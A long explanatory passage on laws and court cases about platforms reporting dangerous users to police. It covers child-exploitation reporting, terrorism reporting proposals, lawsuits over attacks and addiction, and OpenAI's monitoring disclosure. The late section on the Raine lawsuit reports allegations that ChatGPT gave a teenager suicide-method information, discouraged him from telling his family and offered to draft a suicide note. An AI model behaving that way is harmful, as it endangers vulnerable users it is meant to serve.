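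A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined. The U.S. Code (2022) set the maximum at $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones. The current U.S. Code sets the maximum by company size, from $600,000 for a smaller company's first failure to $1 million for a large company's later ones. The section has no fine for reporting an innocent person, so an unsure company has a good reason to report.

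The same section of the U.S. Code does not require a company to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. The system depends on the absence of such a duty because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Courts usually consider a search without a warrant unreasonable. The amendment does not normally bind a private company, but it does when the company acts as the government's agent.

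The Supreme Court's leading case on the point, from 1989, concerned railroads that tested their workers for drugs. Federal rules required some of the tests and allowed others. The government conceded that the required tests made the railroads its agents, and the Court held that even the optional ones could do so, because the government had encouraged and endorsed them. If Congress ordered platforms to search every account, courts would probably treat each search as a warrantless government search and exclude the evidence it found. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) concluded in the Stanford study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that such an order would be "unconstitutional and self-defeating."

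The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how easily a search prompted by a platform's report can count as a government search. AOL's software stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one of its four attached images matched the hash of a known abuse image. AOL reported him to NCMEC, as the law required. An analyst there opened the email, looked at all four images and alerted the police. The trial judge admitted the evidence, reasoning that NCMEC was a private body and that it had only repeated AOL's search.

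The appeals court rejected both. Congress had given NCMEC powers that no private citizen has, such as the right to receive illegal images knowingly, and had required companies to report to it. The court therefore considered NCMEC part of the government, and held that even if it was not, it had acted as the government's agent. NCMEC had also gone further than AOL by opening the email and viewing three images the software had not matched. The ruling concerned NCMEC's actions, not AOL's scan. When other defendants have argued that the reporting law turns companies into government agents, judges have repeatedly disagreed, often citing the clause that leaves searching optional.

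That clause has some awkward effects. NCMEC hesitates to tell companies what to look for or how to write a good report, because its advice might turn them into agents too. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that police need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has looked at it. Companies often report hash matches automatically, without anyone viewing the file, so police may have to get a warrant to find out how serious a report is. Two other appeals courts have held that police don't need a warrant in such cases.

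Because searching is left to the companies, the number of reports also depends heavily on which of them choose to look. Facebook sent about 17.8 million reports in 2023, while Apple, which also stores huge numbers of photographs, sent 267. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026), reports about users in the European Union fell by about 58 percent after EU privacy rules barred voluntary scanning in December 2020. Companies could still report what they came across, but without scanning they found much less. Reports stayed low until a temporary exemption took effect, and that exemption expired in April 2026.

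### Why police cannot sort the reports

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports for the year, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the reports, and members of the public sent about 170,000. NCMEC identified more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The total was well below the 36.2 million reports in 2023. Neither total shows how many offenders or victims there were, because hundreds of reports can concern the same person.

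In more than a tenth of the companies' reports, NCMEC could not tell where the offence took place. Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none had information that would help police find an offender or a victim. Two chatbot makers, Character Technologies and X.AI, were also among the dozen companies whose reports lacked a location more than half the time. NCMEC noted that Amazon and X.AI had improved a good deal by early 2026.

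The Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people at companies, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere, and found that officers struggled both with the number of reports and with telling which to investigate first. Two reports might each concern a user who had uploaded a single image, with nothing in them to show that one would lead nowhere and the other to a child the user was still abusing. One investigation that started from a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

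Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, but companies add to it. They leave parts of the form blank, and when they report old images that people share as jokes or in outrage, they don't tick the box that would identify them as such. These images are still illegal, so companies have to report them even when they are sure nobody will prosecute. One local officer told Grossman and colleagues that 90 percent of the reports he received were "garbage," although a regional task force had already filtered them. An officer in a better-funded department thought very few were useless, which suggests that a report's value depends partly on whether anyone has time to work on it.

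Fear of blame also affects how companies report. An employee at a company new to the system told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," then asked whether that was right. Police officers complained that companies marked too many reports as high priority, and suspected them of doing so to shift the blame if something happened to the victim. Officers stop other work to handle high-priority reports, so an unnecessary one can delay help for another child.

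Companies also leave out things they know. One officer kept receiving reports that listed several recent password changes, which made him suspect that the accounts had been hacked. The company never said it suspected hacking, so he felt obliged to investigate each account's owner. In one recent case, the account had been hacked. Some companies avoid giving their own interpretation because an error might damage a prosecution or expose them to criticism. Another company adds its assessment and repeatedly tells the police to check it, and officers found its reports exceptionally helpful.

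Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, described several improvements within months of the Stanford study. Companies once had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time an officer asked for more. They must now keep it for a year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

The wider duty also produced many more reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put companies' reports of child sex trafficking at 8,480 in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after the change. NCMEC regards the higher figure as a more realistic picture of the crime. That may be right, but trafficking is harder to recognise than an abuse image, and the count doesn't show whether companies reported more real cases or just became more cautious.

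### What the reports achieve, and what they cost

Between 5 and 7.6 percent of the reports sent to the regional task forces in the United States lead to an arrest, according to estimates from a witness before Congress and a police officer. An officer on one of these task forces estimated that 3.8 percent of his state's reports in 2022 led the police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed. These figures are rough, but even a few percent of several hundred thousand reports a year would mean thousands of arrests or children helped. Many of the remaining reports concern real offences that the police lacked the time or evidence to pursue. Most of the people Grossman and colleagues quoted wanted to repair the system, not abolish it.

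The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) described the harm a false positive can do. In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom the paper called Mark, photographed his son's swollen genitals to track the problem. When his wife called to arrange a video appointment, a nurse asked for pictures for the doctor to review beforehand. Mark's phone automatically copied his photographs to Google's servers. Hash matching would not have caught new images like these, but Google also used an AI tool to detect unknown abuse images, and that tool flagged them. According to Google, a human reviewer would then have checked them.

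Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his email, contacts, photographs of his son's early years and phone number, which was also with Google. The company reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach Mark to tell him because Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark later sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

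The same thing happened to a father in Houston a day later, and the police cleared him too. Neither man got his account back, though one recovered some of his data from the police, according to an update in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Google stood by both decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs and had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning.

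The reporter saw Mark's photographs and thought it understandable that Google had flagged them. The images were explicit, and a reviewer could not see that he had taken them for an innocent reason. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Jon Callas of the digital-rights group EFF thought there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more," since few people would want to publicise such an accusation. Such cases would not be identifiable in the official figures either. The CyberTipline reported alerting the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, and The New York Times found that this count included both men's sons.

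### Reporting terrorism in the United States

Mark's problem is harder to solve in laws about violence. An image of child abuse is usually illegal whatever the sharer's intent, and software can recognise a known copy, but a sentence about killing people may be a threat, a joke or a line from a story, and reviewers often cannot tell which from the words alone. The proposals and laws that followed differed in how sure a company had to be before it reported a user, and in whether it had to search for such content.

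| Law or proposal | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Penalty for not reporting | Duty to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child exploitation law, 18 U.S.C. 2258A (2008) | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | NCMEC, which informs police | Fine of up to $1 million | No |
| US terrorist activity bill (2015, not passed) | Actual knowledge of "terrorist activity" | Authorities chosen by the Attorney General | None specified | No |
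| German network enforcement law, section 3a (2021) | Signs of a listed crime in a post that users complained about and the platform removed | Federal Criminal Police Office | Fine of up to €50 million | No |
| Canadian online harms proposal (2021, dropped) | Suspected imminent risk of serious harm, or, in a second option, certain crimes | Federal police, or police and the intelligence service | Up to 3% of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever was higher | Yes |
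| EU terrorist content regulation, Article 14(5) (2021) | Awareness of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life | Police or prosecutors in the country concerned, or Europol if the country is unclear | Set by each member state | No general duty |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 (2022) | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime that threatens life or safety | Police or courts in the country concerned; if that is unclear, the company's home authorities or Europol | Up to 6% of global turnover | No general duty |

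The first US attempt to make platforms report users, in July 2015, was section 603 of a bill to authorise spending on the intelligence agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Legislative Proposals on Terrorist Use of Social Media* gives conflicting accounts of the section's purpose. A Senate aide said it would stop companies from deleting terrorist material without telling the government, as Facebook had done with Michael Adebowale's accounts before the murder of Lee Rigby. Another official said its main purpose was to give companies more legal protection when they reported users. The section did not define "terrorist activity," and the Council on Foreign Relations asked what would happen to a company that did not report it.

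Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped write Section 230, blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a debate. In *Intelligence Authorization Bill for Fiscal Year 2016*, Wyden (2015) quoted an industry group's warning that such a vague duty would create "an impossible compliance problem" and flood the government with reports of little value. He added that no law enforcement or intelligence agency had suggested that the section would help catch terrorists. The Senate removed the section in September (The Intercept, 2015).

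On December 2, 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Six days later, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr reintroduced the section as a separate bill, the Requiring Reporting of Online Terrorist Activity Act. Inside Privacy's *Senators Introduce Online Terrorist Activity Reporting Bill* noted that the bill still did not define terrorist activity. Feinstein argued that information from companies could be the key to stopping an attack, and that the bill would only require companies to report what they saw, not search for it.

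Wyden thought that was the bill's weakness. In Morning Consult's *Legislation Mandating Social Media Sites Report ‘Any Terrorist Activity’ Back in Senate* (2015), he argued that companies which "stuck their heads in the sand" would escape responsibility, while those that looked but failed to report something would break the law. He also cited FBI director James Comey, who had called the proposal interesting but said companies were already "pretty good about telling us what they see."

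The child exploitation law only partly supports Wyden's prediction. It too applies only to companies that know about an offence, yet the largest companies constantly search for child exploitation material because they do not want it on their services. Apple searched much less, but it does not seem to have been trying to avoid knowledge of offences. In 2021 it announced plans to scan users' photographs, then postponed them after privacy groups objected. The incentive to look away might have been stronger for terrorism, because companies could not have been sure what they were supposed to report.

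More than 30 civil liberties groups, library associations and trade bodies opposed the bill in a letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition opposes the Requiring Reporting of Online Terrorist Activity Act*. They expected cautious companies to send an "unmanageable glut of false leads." The government could have kept a reported person's messages indefinitely under suspicion of terrorism. Nobody would have had to tell that person, so they could not have contested the report. The groups also doubted the bill was necessary, because companies could already go to the police under the emergency disclosure exception.

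The bill never got a vote. ProPublica's page for the *Requiring Reporting of Online Terrorist Activity Act* lists its last action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Its opponents were right at least about the definition. Companies struggle to report abuse images well even though the law defines them and software can match them, and this bill would have required companies to report something its sponsors had not defined.

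### Germany and Canada

Germany defined the duty to report more precisely. In 2021, after a series of far-right attacks, it added section 3a to its Network Enforcement Act, which already required large social networks to remove illegal posts. The section listed the crimes that platforms had to report, including threats of murder and incitement of terrorist attacks. It applied to platforms with more than two million users, which had to send the police the content and information about the user, according to JURIST's *Germany administrative court holds new online hate speech regulation violates EU law* (2022). Critics objected that police could receive a user's data before it was clear that there had been a crime, according to Reuters' *German court rules against online hate-speech law* (2022).

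*YouTube vs. das NetzDG* (Holznagel, 2021) reported in July 2021 that Google had asked the Administrative Court in Cologne to rule that section 3a did not bind YouTube. Meta brought a similar case. The reporting duty took effect on February 1, 2022, and on March 1 the court decided that the two companies did not have to comply for the time being, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

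The eco Association, which represents internet companies, welcomed the decision. In a statement the next day, its chair, Oliver Süme, said the court had made clear that law enforcement was the job of the state and not of social platforms (eco Association, 2022). The legal problem was narrower. Germany had broken the EU's country-of-origin rule, under which an online service generally answers to the country where it is based, and both companies had their European headquarters in Ireland. The objection would not apply to the same duty in an EU-wide law. The justice ministry did not appeal, and in an answer published by the Bundestag the government pointed to the reporting duty that the Digital Services Act would bring in early 2024. The German duty had bound Google and Meta for four weeks, too short a time to show whether it would have helped the police.

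Canada's government went further in July 2021, proposing that platforms take all reasonable measures to identify five kinds of harmful content, including terrorist content and incitement to violence, and remove it within 24 hours of a complaint. It also offered two versions of a duty to report. In one, platforms would tell the federal police when they suspected an imminent risk of serious harm. In the other, they would report certain crimes to the police and some content to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

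Civil liberties groups and academics objected most strongly to the combination of duties. They argued that a platform that had to search everyone's posts, decide quickly and report what it found would be doing police work without a judge's approval, and that its mistakes would probably fall most heavily on minorities the police already watched closely. The government acknowledged in early 2022 that most responses had been critical, and started again with a panel of experts. The online harms bill it introduced in 2024 did not require platforms to report suspected violence to the police. Canada returned to online harms in 2026 with Bill C-34.

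### The European Union's two duties

The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, requires platforms to remove such content within an hour of an official order. Article 14(5) also requires them to report terrorist content, but only if they know of content that involves an imminent threat to life. Member states set the penalties, and Germany's government proposed its fines in a bill. The regulation covers services that make content available to the public, not private messages, so even if it had been in force in 2012, Facebook would not have had to report Adebowale's exchange about killing a soldier.

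Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is much broader. Since February 2024 it has applied to all hosting services, which are companies that store information for their users. A company must report if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to somebody's life or safety, even if the crime isn't terrorism and the danger isn't imminent. It must also hand over all the relevant information it has. The Act forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor, and according to its preamble, Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals.

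The incentives resemble those in the US child exploitation law. A company risks a large fine if it ignores a suspicion, and Article 18 sets no penalty for passing on a weak one. It is hard to tell whether this has led to over-reporting. The Act makes companies publish how many official orders and user complaints they receive and how much content they remove, but not how many reports they make under Article 18. Without that number, or any record of what the police did next, outsiders cannot calculate even the rough arrest rates that exist for the CyberTipline.

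Whether Article 18 applies to chatbots is also unsettled. It covers hosting services, which store information that users provide, at those users' request. A chatbot that saves conversations arguably does this with the user's messages, but the company's own system generates the replies. No authority appears to have publicly applied Article 18 to a chatbot maker. If it does apply, a company in OpenAI's position would have to tell the police once its staff suspected that a user was likely to commit a violent crime in the EU.

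## How courts have treated platforms sued over attacks: 2016 to 2026

In 2016 victims of terrorist attacks began suing platforms in US courts, and victims of mass shootings later did the same. By 2026 none appears to have won damages from a judge or jury. As courts rejected one argument, lawyers tried another, accusing the companies first of supporting terrorists, then of recommending extremist posts, and finally of building addictive products. The last argument won large verdicts in 2026, but those cases concerned harm to young users, not attacks by a user on other people.

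### Claims that platforms supported terrorists

In November 2015 a Jordanian police officer shot dead two American contractors, Lloyd Fields and James Creach, at a police training centre in Amman. The Islamic State (ISIS) claimed responsibility. In *Fields v. Twitter*, the men's families sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets Americans seek damages for injuries from international terrorism. They argued that Twitter had given ISIS material support by letting the group open accounts, which it used to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda.

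A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in 2016 under Section 230, reasoning that choosing who may have an account is part of choosing what to publish. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal, holding instead that the Act required a direct relationship between Twitter's conduct and the deaths. The families had alleged that Twitter helped ISIS in general, but not that ISIS used Twitter to recruit the gunman or plan the shooting.

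The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled on Section 230 in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about Hamas attacks between 2014 and 2016 that killed four Americans and wounded a fifth. The plaintiffs argued that Facebook had done more than host Hamas's posts, because its software chose which users to show them to. The majority disagreed, holding that "merely arranging and displaying others' content" did not make Facebook the content's creator or developer. *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a New York ruling on the Buffalo shooting, quoted that passage. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, dissenting in part in *Force*, was most concerned about the software that suggested friends, groups and events, because he thought it went beyond publishing by creating networks of people.

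The Supreme Court addressed support for terrorists in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). On January 1, 2017, an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 amendment to the Anti-Terrorism Act that covers anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance." The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

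Justice Clarence Thomas took the test from a 1983 case about a woman who kept the books for her partner, a burglar. He killed a homeowner during a burglary. She had not known that he would kill anyone, but the court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped to run the criminal business that led to it. Under this test, a defendant is liable if:

1. the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that injured someone;
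2. the defendant was generally aware, when helping, of playing a part in an illegal activity; and
3. the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

Courts assess the third condition by looking at the nature of the act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind. Thomas treated all of these as ways of deciding whether the defendant had consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong. The less help a defendant gave, the more culpable its state of mind would need to be, and vice versa.

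The family met the first two conditions but not the third. The companies knew ISIS used their services, and the Court assumed they had done too little to stop it. But they treated ISIS like any other user, and their software recommended its posts the same way as everyone else's. The family did not claim that the gunman had used any of the three platforms.

Thomas saw the complaint as mainly about a failure to act, and found no legal duty to remove customers after learning that they were using a service for illegal purposes. Otherwise, he reasoned, a phone company could be liable for crimes merely for knowing that some of its customers were criminals. He left open whether a platform could be liable for deliberately promoting a particular terrorist group's posts.

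The Court ruled the same day in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case many people had expected to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom ISIS gunmen killed in Paris in November 2015, had sued over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said most of the complaint would probably fail under *Taamneh*, so it did not need to consider Section 230.

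The aiding-and-abetting provision covers only attacks that a designated foreign terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised. Victims of American gunmen who belonged to no such group therefore could not use it, and they sued under state law instead.

### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

In June 2015 a white supremacist killed nine Black people at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina. A victim's child sued Facebook in *M.P. v. Meta*, claiming that software the company had designed to keep users engaged had directed racist propaganda to the gunman and radicalised him.

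The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that had decided *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected the claim in February 2025. It compared Facebook's software to newspaper editors who decide which articles go on the front page. The court held that Section 230 protects sorting other people's material, whether by an editor or an algorithm, because sorting is a normal part of publishing.

Six months earlier, the Third Circuit in Philadelphia had reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's software had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge" to a 10-year-old girl on her For You Page, the app's feed of recommended videos. The challenge dared viewers to choke themselves until they passed out, and she died trying it.

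The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a July 2024 Supreme Court decision about state laws that restricted moderation. The Supreme Court said in that case that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the choice is the platform's own speech, Section 230 does not cover it, because the law protects a company only against claims over information that someone else provided. The girl's mother could therefore continue her case, though the court did not decide whether TikTok was liable for the death.

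Applied to the Charleston and Buffalo cases, *Anderson* would have removed the main defence of any platform whose software had recommended extremist posts, but few judges have followed it. Lindley, writing for the majority on the New York appeals court, called it the only appellate decision supporting the Buffalo plaintiffs' argument about algorithms. The law firm Cahill (2025) described a growing list of courts that disagreed with it.

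Lindley objected that under *Anderson* a platform would be liable for every defamatory post its software recommended. Congress had passed Section 230 to undo that result in the Prodigy case. The objection is strong because nearly every large platform now ranks what it shows.

Lindley also argued, less convincingly, that the law is a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the platforms' favour: Section 230 protects a recommendation if it counts as someone else's speech, and the First Amendment protects it if it is the platform's own. The argument holds in the Buffalo case because the plaintiffs conceded that the First Amendment protected the racist material the gunman had read. It does not hold in every case, because people can be liable for their own speech, including defamation, and Lindley's first objection depends on that possibility. TikTok had not raised a First Amendment defence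 in *Anderson*, so the Third Circuit did not have to consider one.

### Design claims and the Buffalo lawsuits

In a design claim, plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company built its product. The leading example is *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2021. Snapchat's Speed Filter displayed how fast a user was moving. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them used the filter. Their parents argued that it encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue because Snap made the filter itself and the claim did not depend on what any user had posted. It added that they could not have sued Snap for showing the young men other users' videos of speeding.

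Survivors and relatives of the victims of the 2022 Buffalo shooting used a similar argument in four lawsuits against Meta, Google, Reddit, Snap, Discord, Amazon, Twitch, 4chan and others. They said the platforms had addicted the teenage gunman, and that his addiction had isolated him and left him open to radicalisation. Some of the platforms did not recommend posts, so the plaintiffs also pointed to features such as badges and "streaks," which reward people for using a service often.

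In March 2024 the trial judge, Justice Paula Feroleto, denied the companies' requests for dismissal, though she acknowledged that their Section 230 defence "may ultimately prove true." In July 2025 the appeals court reversed her decision by three votes to two.

Lindley reasoned that Section 230 barred the claim if the plaintiffs blamed the racist posts the gunman had seen, and that if they blamed only the addictive features, they could not show that those features had caused the massacre. He wrote that nobody could plausibly say the gunman would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos."

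Justice Nowak replied in dissent that the plaintiffs were complaining about features the companies had built, including overnight notifications, autoplaying videos and endless feeds. The companies could have fixed many of these without removing any posts, for example by letting users limit their own time or by warning parents. Nowak also thought the gunman had all but admitted the addiction when he wrote, "I'm a literal addict to my phone."

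Nowak's answer is stronger on Section 230 than on causation. The suggested changes would not have required the companies to judge anyone's posts. But millions of teenagers use products with the same features and never attack anyone, so the plaintiffs still had to explain what made this user violent, and the most obvious explanation was the racist material.

The plaintiffs took the case to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Their lawyers, Gupta Wessler (2026), argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of content. They added that even if content had helped cause the attack, the duty to design a safe product differed from a publisher's duties. On November 23, 2026, the court ruled for the companies, four to three.

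The short, unsigned majority opinion divided the companies into two groups, according to *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026). The court upheld the Section 230 dismissal for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the complaints had not identified their addictive features. For Meta, Google, Reddit and the services Meta and Google owned, it relied on causation, holding that the gunman's crime was so far out of the ordinary that it broke the legal link between the platforms' design and the deaths. In a footnote, the majority limited this conclusion to cases like Buffalo, where the platforms had allegedly harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs directly.

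Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote. She agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged wrongful design by this second group of companies, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. The companies still won because Halligan thought the attack was too remote a consequence of the design, given how carefully the gunman had researched and planned it. She knew of no court that had found that provocative content legally caused a violent crime. She warned that if a statistical link between social media use and violence were enough, a platform could be liable for harmful acts by any of its users.

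The three dissenters would have let the case against the second group continue. They pointed to the gunman's description of himself as an online addict whose mental health had badly declined, according to the Associated Press report by Peltz (2026), *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. A lawyer for one of the families said they were considering their legal options.

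The ruling did not match where the public placed blame after the attack. Even the dissenters would have dismissed the case against 4chan, where the state's attorney general said the gunman had absorbed his ideology, and against Discord, which had held his private log. The court did not have to decide whether Discord should have found the log.

### The 2026 verdicts over harm to young users

Plaintiffs did much better when a platform had allegedly harmed its own user. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman. She had become addicted to social media as a child and said it had worsened her mental health. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that jurors blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety.

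The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 percent. The punitive damages were $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

Section 230 came up repeatedly during the trial. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, rather than on the videos' content. The judge denied the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still decide that the claim depended on content. The appeal could affect thousands of similar lawsuits.

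The sums were much larger in New Mexico, where the state had sued Meta. On March 24 a jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). That total implies 75,000 violations.

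A judge then held a second trial without a jury and in August ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reported that the money was for treatment and prevention programmes, after the judge found that Meta had helped fuel a mental health crisis among the state's young people. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported that Meta also had to take measures to protect its youngest users. The state had asked the judge to stop minors from sending encrypted messages, which a platform cannot read. A design claim can therefore lead to a demand for more monitoring, even though it does not accuse the company of missing a dangerous message.

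A second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements before it had properly begun, leaving no ruling for other courts to follow. Meta settled during jury selection on October 30, 2026, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap, the last defendant, settled with both plaintiffs the following Monday. Google and TikTok had also settled, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

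These cases avoided the problem that defeated the Buffalo plaintiffs because the product harmed its own user, so no one else's decision to commit murder came between the design and the injury. The New York majority used the same distinction when it limited its ruling to people whom a user had attacked.

### What knowing about a dangerous user has counted for

None of the attack cases shows clearly how courts treat a platform whose staff know that a particular user is planning violence. In *Taamneh* the companies knew only that ISIS members were among their users, and the Buffalo plaintiffs based their case on the products' design. The best evidence comes from lawsuits over other crimes and from one lawsuit over a killing that a platform was blamed for not preventing.

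The Second Circuit decided *Herrick v. Grindr* in 2019. Herrick's former boyfriend had created fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app, and used them to send more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace for sex. Herrick and others reported the profiles about a hundred times. The court held that Section 230 barred his main claims, even though he had also tried to frame them as complaints about an unsafe product. Grindr's knowledge of the abuse did not change the result, just as AOL's knowledge had not in *Zeran*.

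Judge Paul Matey challenged that approach in a separate opinion in *Anderson*. He argued that Section 230 should not protect a company that knowingly continues to distribute harmful material. This revived the distinction between publishers and distributors that *Zeran* had rejected. But his argument was about continuing to distribute a post, and would not by itself require a company to report the person who wrote it.

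Failure-to-warn claims have a better chance of getting past Section 230. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men had used the site to find women, lure them to fake auditions, and drug and rape them. She alleged that the company knew about the men from an outside source before they attacked her. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the company could have warned users without removing or changing anything on the site. The same reasoning could apply to a claim that a company should have alerted the police, since that does not require removing anything either.

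The woman still lost when the case went back to the trial court. The judge found that the company had no duty to warn because it did not have the special relationship with her or the men that *Tarasoff* required. A company without Section 230 immunity could therefore know about two specific predators and still not be liable for failing to warn about them.

An Ohio appeals court reached a similar conclusion about Facebook in 2020. The family of Robert Godwin, the victim of the 2017 Cleveland killing, argued that the company should have warned people about his killer. Facebook had promised improvements after public criticism, but the court upheld the dismissal of the case because the company had no special relationship with the killer that would have created a legal duty to control him or warn others.

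No US court appears to have held a platform liable for failing to tell the police about a dangerous user. *Taamneh* makes such a claim harder, because ignoring a threat is only a failure to act, and Thomas looked for an independent duty before treating inaction as assistance. But the rulings on causation would help a company less if its staff had read the threat. The New York majority found that the Buffalo massacre was not a foreseeable result of how companies had designed their products. A company whose employees had reviewed a user's plans for a shooting would find it much harder to call the shooting unforeseeable, and would probably have to argue that it had no duty to act.

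## Chatbot makers disclose that they monitor and refer users: 2025

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its employees read some ChatGPT conversations in which users seem to be planning violence, and that it may report those users to the police. Matthew and Maria Raine had sued the company that day over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their lawsuit did not concern violence against other people, but OpenAI's response to it exposed chatbot makers to the complaints about surveillance that social media companies had already faced.

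### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Within months he was writing to it about his anxiety and then about suicide. He died on April 11, 2025, and his parents found the conversations afterwards. They claim that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They mainly blame ChatGPT's design. Plaintiffs in the social media addiction cases also blamed product design, but in this case ChatGPT itself generated the words the parents object to.

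Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in Adam's conversations and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 had confidence scores above 50 percent and 23 had scores above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. The Raines say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

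On the morning he died, Adam uploaded a photograph which showed his preparations, and the same software scored its self-harm risk at 0 percent. A company that looked only at the scores of single messages could therefore have missed the most urgent one. The Raines argue that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, and that doing so would have shown his condition worsening over several months.

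In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. By then his parents had changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase any damages, TIME (2025) reported.

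### The process OpenAI described

OpenAI did not mention Adam Raine by name in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during a crisis had persuaded it to do so sooner. Most of the post was about users in distress. One paragraph dealt with users who might hurt someone else, and set out the following process:

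1. OpenAI detects a user who appears to be planning to harm others.
2. It sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers trained on its usage policies.
3. The reviewers can act against the account, which includes banning the user.
4. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement."

Under this process, OpenAI could ban a user as dangerous even if the case did not meet its threshold for referral to police. That threshold was also narrower than the US emergency disclosure exception, which has not required immediate danger since 2002. OpenAI said only that it "may" refer cases, so it could choose not to call the police even when a case met the threshold.

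The post did not explain how the detection worked. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) later listed the company's tools, which included classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threats), reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. By then, the company had also made its referral criteria more flexible, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

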